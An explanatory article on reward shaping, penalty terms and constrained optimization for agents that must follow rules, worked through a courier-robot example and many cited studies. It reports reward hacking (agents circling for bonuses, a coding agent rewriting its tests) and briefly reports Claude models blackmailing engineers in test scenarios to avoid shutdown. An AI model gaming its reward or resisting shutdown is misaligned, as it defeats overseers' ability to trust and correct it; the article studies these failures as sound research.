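# Reward shaping and misspecified rewards for agents that must follow rules while pursuing a task

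## What is a reward, and why add terms for rules?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error in some environment. A reward function, which the designer writes or trains, gives the agent a number after each step or at the end of an attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the agent so that later attempts earn a higher total. Engineers have used this method to train game-playing programs, walking robots and, at scale since 2022, language models. The method is attractive because nobody has to show the agent the correct action. This is also its main hazard, because training strengthens any behaviour that earns a high reward, whether or not the designer intended it.

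Many agents have to follow rules while they pursue a task. For example, a delivery robot should stay off private land, and a coding agent should not rewrite the tests that its code has to pass. The obvious way to teach a rule is to add a term to the reward that penalizes each violation or gives a bonus for compliance. The reward is the sum of all its terms, so what the agent learns depends on the size of the penalty or bonus relative to the other terms.

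### States, actions and returns

Researchers usually write the task down as a Markov decision process, a list of five items:

M = ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩

S is the set of states the agent can be in, and A is the set of actions it can take. T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. R is the reward function, and γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1, is the discount factor. "Markov" means that each state must include everything about the past that affects the future, so that T and R depend only on the current state and action. For example, if a robot must ring the bell before it enters, its state must record whether it has rung.

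The agent's way of choosing actions in each state is its policy. Its return is the total reward over an episode, meaning one attempt from start to finish, with later rewards discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 20 counts as 20 on the first step and about 7.7 on the tenth. With γ = 1, timing makes no difference, which is fine as long as episodes end. The best policy has the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over random outcomes.

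One common family of training methods compares the return from each of the agent's attempts with a baseline, such as the average return of other attempts. Training then makes actions more probable if their attempt beat the baseline and less probable if it fell short. The designer's intentions affect this calculation only through the return.

### How language models fit the scheme

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) maps this process onto the same five items. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the model is the policy. The state and action fully determine the next state, which is the old text plus the new token. The reward is typically zero until the response is complete, when the model receives a single score, and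 nearly all training frameworks set γ to 1. An agent that uses tools has a longer episode, in which the model alternates between its own text, calls to tools such as a search engine, and the results. The usual outcome reward, as *TRACE* (2026) describes it, still comes only after the whole run.

That score may come from a reward model, which is a separate network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. It may also come from a fixed program that compares the answer with a known solution or runs a suite of tests, or from another language model acting as judge. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes using simple rule-based checkers or test cases where work is easy to verify, and elsewhere a model that grades attempts against written criteria. All of these scores are proxies, measurable stand-ins for what the designer wants. For example, passing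 the tests is a good proxy for working software until the agent finds a way to pass them that leaves the software broken.

DeepSeek and many others train models with Group Relative Policy Optimization, an algorithm that compares the scores of several attempts by the model at the same prompt. Suppose two attempts at a coding task both pass the tests, but one also deletes a user's files. If the reward depends only on the tests, both attempts get the same score, and training reinforces them equally.

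### Three reasons for adding a term

Designers add terms to a reward for different purposes, and papers often call all of these additions "reward shaping". In each case, the agent trains on R + F, where R is the task reward, given for achieving the goal, and F is the addition.

The oldest purpose of adding terms to a reward is to speed up learning. An untrained agent may act for a long time before it succeeds once, so a reward that arrives only at the end of a long task gives it little to learn from. A designer can therefore also reward signs of progress, such as getting closer to the destination. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) gives the classical standard for such additions: the agent trains on R + F, where R is the original reward and F is the added term, but its performance is judged on R alone. The added term should help the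 agent find the best policy for the original task without changing which policy is best. Potential-based shaping guarantees that the best policy stays the same under stated conditions. For language models that use tools, the added rewards are usually given for individual tool calls. According to *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), such rewards tend not to reflect broader progress and may even impair training.

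A term can also express a preference. The developers of DeepSeek-V4 applied different length penalties in training its different reasoning modes, so that some modes think briefly and others at length. A more elaborate case is the reward for a research agent in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026):

R = 0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × search

The rubric score, from 0 to 1, measures how well a report meets criteria written for that question. If the format score has the same range, a report that fails completely on format can make up the loss with a rubric score 0.4 higher. This is acceptable when the format is a preference, because the designer is content for the agent to trade one score for the other at the rate set by the weights.

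The third purpose is to enforce a rule, and here the designer does not want the agent to trade at all. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, use the simplest form of such a reward. Their test puts a newcomer into a simulated community, where it runs errands while working out a local rule that nobody has told it. At each step the newcomer receives

R = R_task − λω

where ω is 1 if it has just broken the rule and 0 if it has not. The term −λω is a specification reward, one added so that the agent follows a rule, and λ (lambda), the penalty weight, is the cost of one violation. The simulation computes ω without error. Outside a simulation some monitor, whether a program, a model or a person, has to notice the violation before anyone can charge for it.

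Treating these purposes as one causes confusion because they require the added term F to do opposite things. Yang and colleagues describe shaping as a way to speed up learning or encourage desired behaviour "without substantially altering the optimal policy". That condition suits a hint, but when the best policy for the task breaks a rule, a term added to enforce the rule works only if it changes which policy is best. The measure of success must also change, because an agent that gives up a violation that raises task reward looks worse on task reward alone. Li and colleagues therefore report joint success, which requires an agent to finish the whole task with no violation in the same episode.

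### What the task reward leaves out

An agent sometimes learns a rule from the task reward alone, because violating the rule hurts its performance on the task. For example, a delivery robot that breaks down whenever it drives into water will learn to avoid water, because it can't deliver anything when it's broken.

Other rules protect something outside the task. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagine a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment in effect gives no value to the rest, even though the designer never chose that, so even a tiny advantage for the task is enough to justify major damage. They argue that the designer should have written something closer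 to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

The designer could subtract reward for breaking the vase. Amodei and colleagues accept this but note that the agent could disrupt many other things in the room, from electrical sockets to the paint on the walls, and that listing every possible disruption may not be feasible. A specification reward covers only the violations that somebody thought of and found a way to measure.

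DeepSeek trained its language model R1-Zero purely on rule-based rewards. The model's reasoning improved, but its writing got worse. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that R1-Zero mixed languages within its answers. The reward didn't discourage this because mixing languages doesn't make an answer incorrect. For the successor, R1, DeepSeek added later stages of training on examples and preferences to fix the model's language.

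Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by making the violation impossible. A fence keeps a robot off the grass whatever its reward, and Yang and colleagues describe methods that guarantee a required output format by blocking any token that would break it. Rewards matter for rules that an agent can still break. NormGym focuses on such rules. The newcomer can make forbidden moves and can finish its task without following the rule, and Li and colleagues construct every test episode so that the shortest path violates it.

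### A courier and a lawn

In an invented example with no discounting (γ = 1), a courier robot earns 20 for delivering a parcel and loses 1 for every move. The permitted route to the door takes 10 moves. A shortcut across a lawn takes 6, but the robot is forbidden to enter the lawn. The robot can also stay where it is.

| Behaviour | Delivery | Cost of moves | Return | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
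| Permitted route | 20 | 10 | 10 | yes |
| Across the lawn | 20 | 6 | 14 | no |
| Staying put | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

The best policy under this reward is to cross the lawn, because the reward doesn't include the rule and breaking it is worth 4. More training won't fix this, and a more capable robot would find the shortcut sooner.

Small changes to the numbers can determine whether the task reward alone teaches the rule. If the lawn were so soft that crossing it took 12 moves, the shortcut would return 8 and the robot would learn to keep off the grass without a penalty for walking on it. If moves did not reduce the return, both routes would return 20, and the robot might settle on whichever it found first. A designer who saw it take the path could easily conclude, wrongly, that it had learned the rule.

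The table includes staying put because it never breaks the rule. A designer who counted only violations would call the motionless robot a complete success, and a badly chosen penalty can produce that robot. Adding a penalty with weight λ for crossing the lawn lowers the shortcut's return to 14 − λ and leaves the other two returns unchanged, provided that the monitor flags every crossing and nothing else.

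### Three ways of failing

If the designer adds a penalty, trains the robot, and still finds it on the lawn, the reward may be misspecified, meaning that its best policy is not what the designer intended. The courier's original reward is a clear example. Amodei and colleagues describe this kind of failure as one that persists "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". Reward hacking, in which an agent obtains high reward through behaviour that nobody intended, often results from a misspecified reward.

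An agent may also fail to learn the best behavior even when the reward is right. If λ is 10, the shortcut returns 4 and the permitted route is best, with a return of 10. An untrained courier that moves at random will seldom reach the door in its early attempts. Each move subtracts 1 from its return and usually brings nothing, so it may learn to stand still, for a return of 0. It may instead find the shortcut across the lawn first and keep using it, for a return of 4.

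Something similar happened with small language models trained to answer questions by searching. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compares three rewards, each over three training runs with different random seeds. One gave credit only when the answer matched the reference exactly, and another gave partial credit for overlapping words. After equal amounts of training, the exact-match reward had produced the worst results in every run, even when scored by exact matches. The comparison was small, but it shows that poor results under a reward do not prove that the reward is misspecified.

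The last possibility is that the robot learned the right behaviour in training but the behaviour does not carry over to new settings. If the lawn was always to the left of the path during training, "keep off the grass" and "keep right" earned identical returns, and the robot may have learned to keep right. At a house with the lawn on the right, it still drives well, but it drives across the grass. This is called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), for example, an agent rewarded for reaching a coin had learned to run to the end of the level. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that this can happen even when the designer has specified the goal perfectly. It can also occur alongside a misspecified reward.

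Each of these failures can put a robot on the grass, but the designer can tell them apart by comparing the routes' returns and checking where the robot crosses. If crossing the lawn earns more than the permitted route under the training reward, the reward needs changing. If the permitted route earns more but the robot still crosses in the places where it trained, the problem is in the learning. If it crosses only in new places, it needs more varied training, and a heavier penalty in the old places would do little.

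Nobody can add up a language model's returns so neatly, so finding the cause of its misbehaviour takes experiments. The AI company Anthropic looked for a cause after its Claude models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Either misaligned rewards had encouraged the behaviour, or it came from the model's earlier training on text and later training had failed to discourage it. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* attributes the behaviour mainly to the second cause, because the vast majority of the company's alignment training had been chat without tools, and what the models learned there had not carried over to work as agents.

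## Which extra rewards change what an agent learns to do?

Some terms F that designers add to a task reward R change which policy is best, while others cannot, however large they are. Researchers worked out which terms change the best policy after several bonuses that looked harmless produced absurd behaviour.

### Bonuses that make circling pay

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. According to a passage from their paper quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), the agent rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It had learned to earn the bonus, which it collected on the part of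 each circle where it headed towards the goal, without being punished on the rest.

*Shaping* (Parr, 2024) describes a similar case in robot soccer. The designers wanted a player to score goals and added a reward for getting the ball, but the player "vibrates" against the ball, touching it over and over, and never tries to score. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes the same behaviour as toggling between two states, in contact with the ball and out of contact.

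The courier earns 20 for a delivery and loses 1 per move. Suppose the designer wants to help an untrained courier find the door, and adds 3 for each move that brings it nearer and nothing for a move away. A step forward now earns 3 − 1 = 2 and a step back loses 1, so a two-move loop earns 1. If nothing ends the episode, the courier does best by repeating this loop forever. If every episode stops after 200 steps, its best plan is to move back and forth for 190 steps, which earns 95, and then take the 10-move permitted route, which earns another 40. The total is 135, compared with 40 for going straight to the door.

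The bonus also favours the permitted direct route over the one across the lawn. The permitted route now returns 10 + 30 = 40, while the lawn returns 14 + 18 = 32 because it has only 6 moves that earn the bonus. This is luck, because the bonus simply favours longer routes. If the longer route had crossed the grass, the same bonus would have pushed the courier onto it.

Designers can restrict such a bonus to make it harder to exploit. In *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018), an agent had to come within 100 metres of a destination and earned early rewards from 200 metres. To stop it from circling the destination to collect them repeatedly, the researchers gave early rewards only once per place, and only while the agent was getting closer. The agent could still earn slightly more by taking a longer path.

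### Paying for differences in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that needs no patches. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s) (phi), its potential, which is a rough estimate of how good that state is for the task. Moving from state s to state s′ then adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. With γ = 1, climbing to a higher potential pays exactly as much as falling back costs. Ng and colleagues proved that adding this term leaves the best policies of the original task best, and makes no others best, whatever the environment and whatever potentials the designer picks.

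The proof takes a few lines. Add up the shaping rewards along an episode that visits states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every later term except the last. After T steps, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) sets out, the shaped return G′ and the original return G are related by

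G′ = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The agent cannot influence its starting state, so −Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy. The other extra term, γᵀΦ(s_T), goes to zero in an endless episode if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In an episode that ends, the designer has to remove it by setting the final potential to zero. Only −Φ(s₀) is then left, and it shifts every policy's return equally, so the best policy stays best and the gaps between policies' returns don't change.

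For the courier, let Φ be −3 times the distance to the door, counted in steps along the permitted route. The potential is −30 at the start and 0 at the door. A courier on the path gains 3 for each step nearer and loses 3 for each step back. A courier that crosses the lawn takes fewer steps and gains more per step on average, but its total gain is also 30.

| Behaviour | Task reward alone | With 3 for each move nearer | With Φ = −3 × distance |
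|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted route | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Across the lawn | 14 | 32 | 44 |
| Staying put | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Circling for 190 moves, then the permitted route | −180 | 135 | −150 |

Every figure in the last column is 30 higher than it is under the task reward alone. Even the motionless courier gains 30, because its potential rises from −30 to zero when the episode ends.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, no other form is safe "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". Parr gives the intuition for the case without discounting, where a safe bonus must add up to zero around every loop. If the bonus around some loop has a nonzero total, someone can build an environment in which that total outweighs the task reward. If every loop adds up to zero, and the agent can get from any state to any other,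 the designer can define Φ(s) as the total bonus collected on the way from a fixed state to s. That total is the same for every route, so the bonus is a difference of potentials.

### Why a potential cannot teach a rule

In the table, crossing the lawn still beats the permitted route by 4, and no choice of potential would change that. If the designer set Φ to −1,000 on every square of grass, the courier would lose roughly 1,000 when it stepped onto the lawn and get it back when it stepped off, so the shortcut would still be ahead by 4. Good potential-based shaping helps an agent learn the best policy for the task reward sooner, even if that policy breaks a rule.

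A penalty works because the agent never gets it back. Suppose the courier's state records whether it has crossed the lawn, and the potential Φ is −λ if it has and 0 if it hasn't. With γ = 1, the first step onto the grass reduces the reward by λ, and later moves don't restore it because the record never clears. But to guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, the designer would have to set the potential to zero at the end of the episode, which gives λ back. Without that final change, the shaping reward is an ordinary penalty for crossing the lawn.

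So a specification reward cannot have this guarantee, which also protects against bad design choices. Unlike a badly chosen penalty, a badly chosen potential cannot make the wrong policy best, though it can waste training time.

The designer can still combine the penalty with a potential-based shaping reward F. The total reward is then R − λω + F, and the theorem applies with R − λω in place of the original reward. If the penalty is large enough to make breaking the rules suboptimal, adding hints about distance through F does not change that.

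Some hints outside the potential-based form are also safe under extra conditions. Bahrpeyma points out that the converse concerns only safety in every possible environment, so it doesn't rule out all other hints. The review describes several methods for curiosity bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states. One of them, Generalized Reward Matching, takes back the whole bonus by the end of the episode. Another uses the agent's estimates of future reward to correct any bonus that would put a worse action ahead of a better one. On the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, this method kept the benefit of curiosity, while earlier potential-based corrections did no better than exploration without a bonus. These methods give designers more freedom in choosing hints, but they don't help an agent follow rules, because they are designed to preserve the best policy for the task.

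### Episodes that end early

The final potential is easy to get wrong. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. The first gives a task reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the second gives no task reward but has a potential of 1,000. From a state with potential 0, the shaped reward is 100 + 10γ for the first ending and 1,000γ for the second. If γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, the agent learns to prefer the ending with no task reward.

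An earlier remedy was to give no shaping reward on the last move. Grześ shows that this only shifts the problem one step back, to the states just before the endings. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops solves the problem. A state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the potential must also be zero when a time limit cuts an episode off.

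This means shaping can reward an agent for breaking a rule when doing so ends the episode. In an example from *Reward Machines* (2020), an agent has to fetch coffee, and the episode ends if it breaks a decoration. The potentials before the end are negative and the final one is zero, so shaping gives the agent a reward of 0.9 or 1.0 when it breaks a decoration. The designer cannot assign a lower potential to the bad ending without losing the guarantee. The reward for breakage doesn't make it the best policy, since delivering the coffee earns a matching reward. But the agent can be rewarded for breaking a decoration before it has ever delivered coffee.

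Some researchers give up the guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy so that agents learn faster. If a task gives a reward only at the goal and the final potential is zero, all failed episodes from the same start have the same undiscounted return, whether the agent stopped one step from the goal or a hundred. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) therefore keeps the final potentials, so that episodes ending nearer the goal have higher returns, although this may change the best policy.

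### What an agent reaches in limited training

The theorem is about best policies, and training usually stops before an agent has found one. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains what shaping does in the meantime. His proof concerns Q-learning, a method in which the agent keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s. The number estimates the return from taking that action and acting well afterwards. After a move that earns reward r and leads to s′, the agent corrects the entry by a fraction of the error

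r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

where "max" picks the highest entry for the new state. Now compare two agents. One receives shaping rewards. The other receives none, but every entry in its table starts higher by Φ(s). In the second agent's error, these head starts contribute γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is exactly the shaping reward that the first agent receives. Given the same experience, the two make identical corrections for ever. They also choose actions with the same probabilities, as long as their choices depend only on differences between entries for the same state.

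Potential-based shaping therefore gives the agent a set of starting estimates, which experience gradually corrects. The ideal potential for each state is the best return available from it, which leaves the agent almost nothing to learn. Poor estimates can slow learning. Wiewiora cites earlier work in which an agent whose starting values were too low could need time exponential in the number of states and actions just to find the goal. Optimistic starting values reduced that time to polynomial when the environment had no randomness.

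Ng and colleagues tested potentials based on rough estimates of future reward in simple grids. In the first grid, the agent lost 1 per step and its moves went astray a fifth of the time, so they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In the second, the agent had to collect flags in order, and the potential depended on how many it had collected. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* reports that such potentials can substantially reduce learning time.

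Starting estimates can also make an agent look obedient. A courier that begins with a value of about −1,000 for every square of grass will avoid the lawn for a while, perhaps a long while if it seldom explores. If the designer stops training at that point, the courier will appear to follow the rule. With more exploration, it corrects its estimates and takes the shortcut.

Wiewiora's equivalence holds for agents that store their value estimates in a table, but Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming it holds in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network replaces the table. In theory, adding the same constant to every potential does not change the best policy. But in experiments the review describes, Müller and Kudenko (2025) found that adding a constant measurably improved shaping in deep reinforcement learning.

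The most informative practical comparison is *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, in which Jeon, Heim and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot to run at commanded speeds. The baseline reward was for tracking the command and moving smoothly. They then added three terms, which favoured an upright torso, a body height of 0.60 metres and well-aligned legs. In one version, the robot received these terms directly at every step. In the other, potential-based version, it received only the change in each term from one step to the next. They trained each version, and the baseline alone, ten times.

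All three versions learned to run about equally well. The potential-based version learned only slightly faster, a smaller gain than studies in small grids had suggested. Its results also varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.946, against 1.905 with direct terms and 2.025 with the baseline alone. The versions differed more when Jeon and colleagues multiplied the weights of the added terms by factors from 0.1 to 10. When the direct terms had large weights, the robot ran worse in order to collect them. The reward for an upright torso hurt running the most, because a running body sways and leans. Changing the weights of the potential-based terms had far less effect.

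This robustness is a drawback when the added term is meant as a requirement. The robot ran at an average height of 0.596 metres with the direct term and 0.639 metres with the potential-based term. Jeon and colleagues count the potential-based term's weaker effect on height as an advantage, because they wanted the height term only as guidance. But if a rule had required 0.60 metres, say to clear a low ceiling, only the direct term would have taught the robot to follow it.

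Yet the potential-based terms did change the learned behaviour in one respect. Robots trained on the baseline alone tended to run with their legs turned inward, probably because this kept them from falling early in training, and they kept running this way even though it hurt their performance in fast turns. Both kinds of added term corrected this habit.

The experiment is not a strict test of the theorem, because Jeon and colleagues set γ to 1 in the shaping term while training with a discount factor of 0.99, which technically gives up the guarantee. They did this because the discounted form made learning unstable. The courier example suggests a possible reason. With γ = 0.9, standing still at the start gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−30) + 30 = 3 on every step. Over an endless episode, the discounted sum of these rewards is 30, as the theorem requires, but an agent early in training receives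 a steady reward for doing nothing.

### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to revise the potential as training goes on, for instance because the agent's own estimates have improved. Bahrpeyma sets out the conditions under which the guarantee survives. The central result is a 2012 theorem by Devlin and Kudenko, which replaces the fixed potential with a series Φ₀, Φ₁, Φ₂ and so on:

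F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

A state's potential is the same when the agent leaves as when it entered, so the terms still cancel. If a square's potential is −12 when the courier enters and someone changes it to −6 before the courier leaves, the terms no longer cancel, and a difference of 6 stays in the return.

This mistake is easy to make with modern training software, which often stores past moves and learns from them repeatedly. If the software uses the old potential for the state the agent left but the latest one for the state it reached, the potentials no longer cancel. Recomputing both with the latest potential gives valid shaping at that moment, but the reward then changes slightly each time the potential is revised. The theorem does not cover how a neural network learns from a reward that keeps changing.

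Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) proposed turning any advice into a changing potential over pairs of states and actions, and claimed that the best policy would stay the same if the potential started at zero. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) showed by proof and experiment that the best policy can still change. The original tests missed this flaw because they used only good advice, such as a bonus for moving right or down when the goal was at the bottom right. When Behboudian and colleagues corrected the method, good advice no longer sped up learning. Their own alternative leaves the reward alone and biases the agent's choices towards the advice, with the bias fading to zero over time. With this method, the agent learned faster when the advice was good and still reached the best policy when it was misleading.

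Fading removes an extra reward's influence by the end of training, which suits a hint but would leave a rule unenforced. If the penalty for crossing the lawn fades to zero, the agent has an incentive to cross whenever that helps with its task.

### Shaping for language models and their agents

Potentials used to require task knowledge that people specified by hand. Researchers have built them from lists of subgoals, logical formulas and demonstrations. To reduce the human work, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model that interprets images. Because the shaping is potential-based, the model's errors can slow the agent's learning but cannot change which policy is best.

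Training a language model to follow human preferences already involves an added term that changes the best policy. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the standard objective as the reward model's score minus β times a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of an earlier version. A larger β keeps the model closer to that version, even when moving away would earn a higher score from the reward model. The paper proposes adding a further shaping function, learned across many kinds of prompts.

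Group Relative Policy Optimization compares attempts that all start from the same prompt, and so from the same state. If it compares only their total scores, potential-based shaping adds the same constant to every attempt and the comparison cancels it. Such shaping can make a difference only if the algorithm uses the rewards of individual steps.

A language-model agent never returns to exactly the same state, because its transcript only grows, but it can still repeat an action that earns a bonus. Yi and Song (2026), in *HARNESSMDP*, study a small controller that decides which operation a language-model agent performs next, such as retrieving information, calling a tool, or checking, revising or submitting a result. They prove that potential-based shaping would leave the controller's best policy unchanged, but that a bonus for an operation such as checking can change it. For example, suppose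 submitting at once scores 0.90, and an unnecessary check lowers the score to 0.85 by using up the budget. A bonus of 0.1 for checking raises that total to 0.95, which makes the unnecessary check the better choice.

Yi and Song therefore trained their controller only on the quality of the final result, without either kind of shaping. Quality rose by 18.2 percentage points on an adapted set of customer-service tasks and by 10.0 points on coding. The controller learned to check where checking was associated with better results, which is the right outcome if checks are only a means to good work. But a bank that requires a check before every payment wants one even when the payment would have been correct without it. To teach that through reward, the bank needs a bonus or penalty that can change the best policy.

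## How large must a penalty be, and is a constraint better?

A fixed penalty for each violation is the simplest reward term that can change the best policy. With a penalty weight of λ, the courier's return is 14 − λ for the shortcut, 10 for the permitted route, and 0 for staying put.

### A penalty works as a price

The permitted route is best once the penalty λ exceeds 4, which is what the courier robot gains by breaking the rule. With a penalty of 3, the robot still crosses the grass every day, but with a penalty of 5 it stays off.

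Then roadworks close the permitted route. The courier can now cross the lawn for a reward of 14 − λ or stay put for 0. With a penalty of λ = 5, crossing earns 9, so the courier crosses, even though it has kept off the grass for months. Only a penalty above 14 keeps it off the lawn when the route is closed.

The robot breaks the rule whenever a violation gains it more than the penalty λ, and that gain depends on the alternatives. Suppose an urgent parcel earns 2,000 instead of 20. On an ordinary day, crossing still gains only 4, because both routes deliver the parcel. During roadworks it gains 1,994, because crossing is then the only way to deliver it. A designer who tested λ = 5 on ordinary days, with parcels of every value, would see perfect compliance and not discover that the robot breaks the rule when the road closes.

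If the value of a parcel has no upper limit, no fixed λ is enough, because the reward from a violation could exceed any penalty. Alcaraz (2026) rejects penalties for this reason in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis on agents that follow norms.

A very large λ causes a different problem, because the penalty also applies to accidents. Suppose gusts of wind push the courier onto the grass on 1 in 100 trips along the permitted route. Ignoring any extra moves, that route now returns 10 − 0.01λ, so the courier does best to stay at home once λ passes 1,000. For ordinary parcels, any λ between 14 and 1,000 works. Once some parcels are worth 2,000, no single weight works, because λ must exceed 1,994 to stop the courier crossing the lawn with urgent parcels during roadworks, and at that weight it no longer makes ordinary deliveries on ordinary days.

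### Calculating a large enough penalty

When rewards do have known bounds, a designer can calculate a sufficient penalty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) does this for failures that the agent cannot undo. An agent that enters an unsafe state stays there for ever and loses C on every step. Suppose all other rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and a fatal action leads to an unsafe state within H steps. An agent that takes the fatal action earns at most r_max on each of those H steps and −C from then on. An agent that stays safe earns at least r_min on every step. Comparing the two discounted totals shows that safety is best whenever

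C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

The required penalty C grows exponentially with the delay before failure, because the agent discounts later penalties. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, C must exceed about 1.9 if failure follows within 10 steps, and about 193 if it can take 50. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves that when the penalty exceeds some threshold, every optimal policy for the penalized reward also solves the original problem with its safety constraint. The paper also finds that this threshold can be extremely large for a short-sighted agent.

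The required penalty also depends on the environment. *ROSARL* (2023) calculates the smallest penalty that minimizes the chance of reaching an unsafe state, and finds that it varies with the size of the environment and how much control the agent has. In one example, the agent loses 1 point per step and can get stuck in the same state. If the penalty is too small, the agent scores best by entering the unsafe state to stop losing points.

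These calculations require facts that designers seldom have, such as how long a mistake takes to cause a failure. Designers often try several weights instead and keep the one that works best.

### Trying one weight after another

In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", to run in a wide circle while staying inside a zone narrower than the circle. With a penalty weight of 1, the ant ran for reward and accumulated massive penalties for leaving the zone. With a weight of 5, it kept its penalties to a minimum but never learned to earn any reward. The only other weight they tried was 50, so they missed any useful weights between 1 and 5.

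*Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) collects the arguments against fixed penalties in deep learning generally, not only for agents. The researchers object that a penalty's weight sets how much a violation counts against performance on the task, whereas the designer knows the level that the system has to meet. Finding a weight that achieves that level can take many training runs. In one example, a neural network had to do without at least half of its parameters, and a systematic search for the right weight took seven complete runs.

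They also trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none hit the target. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. They then adjusted the weight automatically during training, using a step size to set how fast it changed. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes, 15 of them hit the target. Accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest. As they acknowledge, a finer search might well have found a fixed weight that worked.

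They also object that a penalty weight makes it harder to hold a company accountable. A company that relaxes a stated limit on violations from 0 to 2% has visibly changed its requirement. If it lowers a penalty weight instead, the change can pass for routine tuning, even if it leads to just as many violations.

The most fundamental objection is that sometimes no weight works at all. Ramirez and colleagues give an example in which the task is to choose a number x between 0 and π/2 that makes cos x as small as possible, while keeping sin x at or below some limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is x = π/6, where cos x is about 0.87. Now replace the limit with a penalty and minimize

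cos x + c sin x

At x = 0 this equals 1, and at x = π/2 it equals the weight c. The curve bulges upwards in between, so its minimum is always at one of the two ends and never at π/6, whatever the weight. If the weight is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1 and breaks the limit. If the weight is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where sin x is well within the limit but cos x has its worst possible value.

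Ramirez and colleagues argue that a requirement nobody is willing to trade away should be written as a constraint. They recommend penalties for preferences and for quantities with no clear threshold. They also accept that constrained training can be unstable, and that a limit met on training data may be violated on new data, though penalties have the same weakness.

### Stating the limit directly

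The standard way to do this for an agent is a constrained Markov decision process. It adds two things to the ordinary kind: a cost function C, which charges for violations, and a limit d. If J(π) is the expected return of policy π and J_C(π) is its expected total cost, the problem is to

maximize J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

If there are several rules, each can have its own cost function and limit. For the courier robot, the cost C could be 1 for a trip that crosses the lawn and 0 otherwise. A limit d of 0.1 would then let the robot cross on at most 10% of trips.

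A policy may choose at random whether to cross. If the courier crosses on a fraction p of its trips, its average task return is 10(1 − p) + 14p, or 10 + 4p. This rises with p, so the best permitted policy crosses on 10% of trips, the most allowed, and averages a return of 10.4.

To find such a policy by training, most methods combine the return and the limit in one formula, called the Lagrangian:

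L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

Here λ is the multiplier. While it stays fixed, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the agent is simply training on a reward with a penalty of λ per violation. The difference is that the training program keeps adjusting λ. After measuring the current policy's cost, it sets

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))

where η is a step size. If the agent violates too often, the penalty rises. If it stays below the limit, the penalty falls, but never below zero. *SGPC* (2026) describes the usual version for agents with neural networks. One network estimates future reward, another estimates future cost, and training alternates between improving the policy and updating the multiplier.

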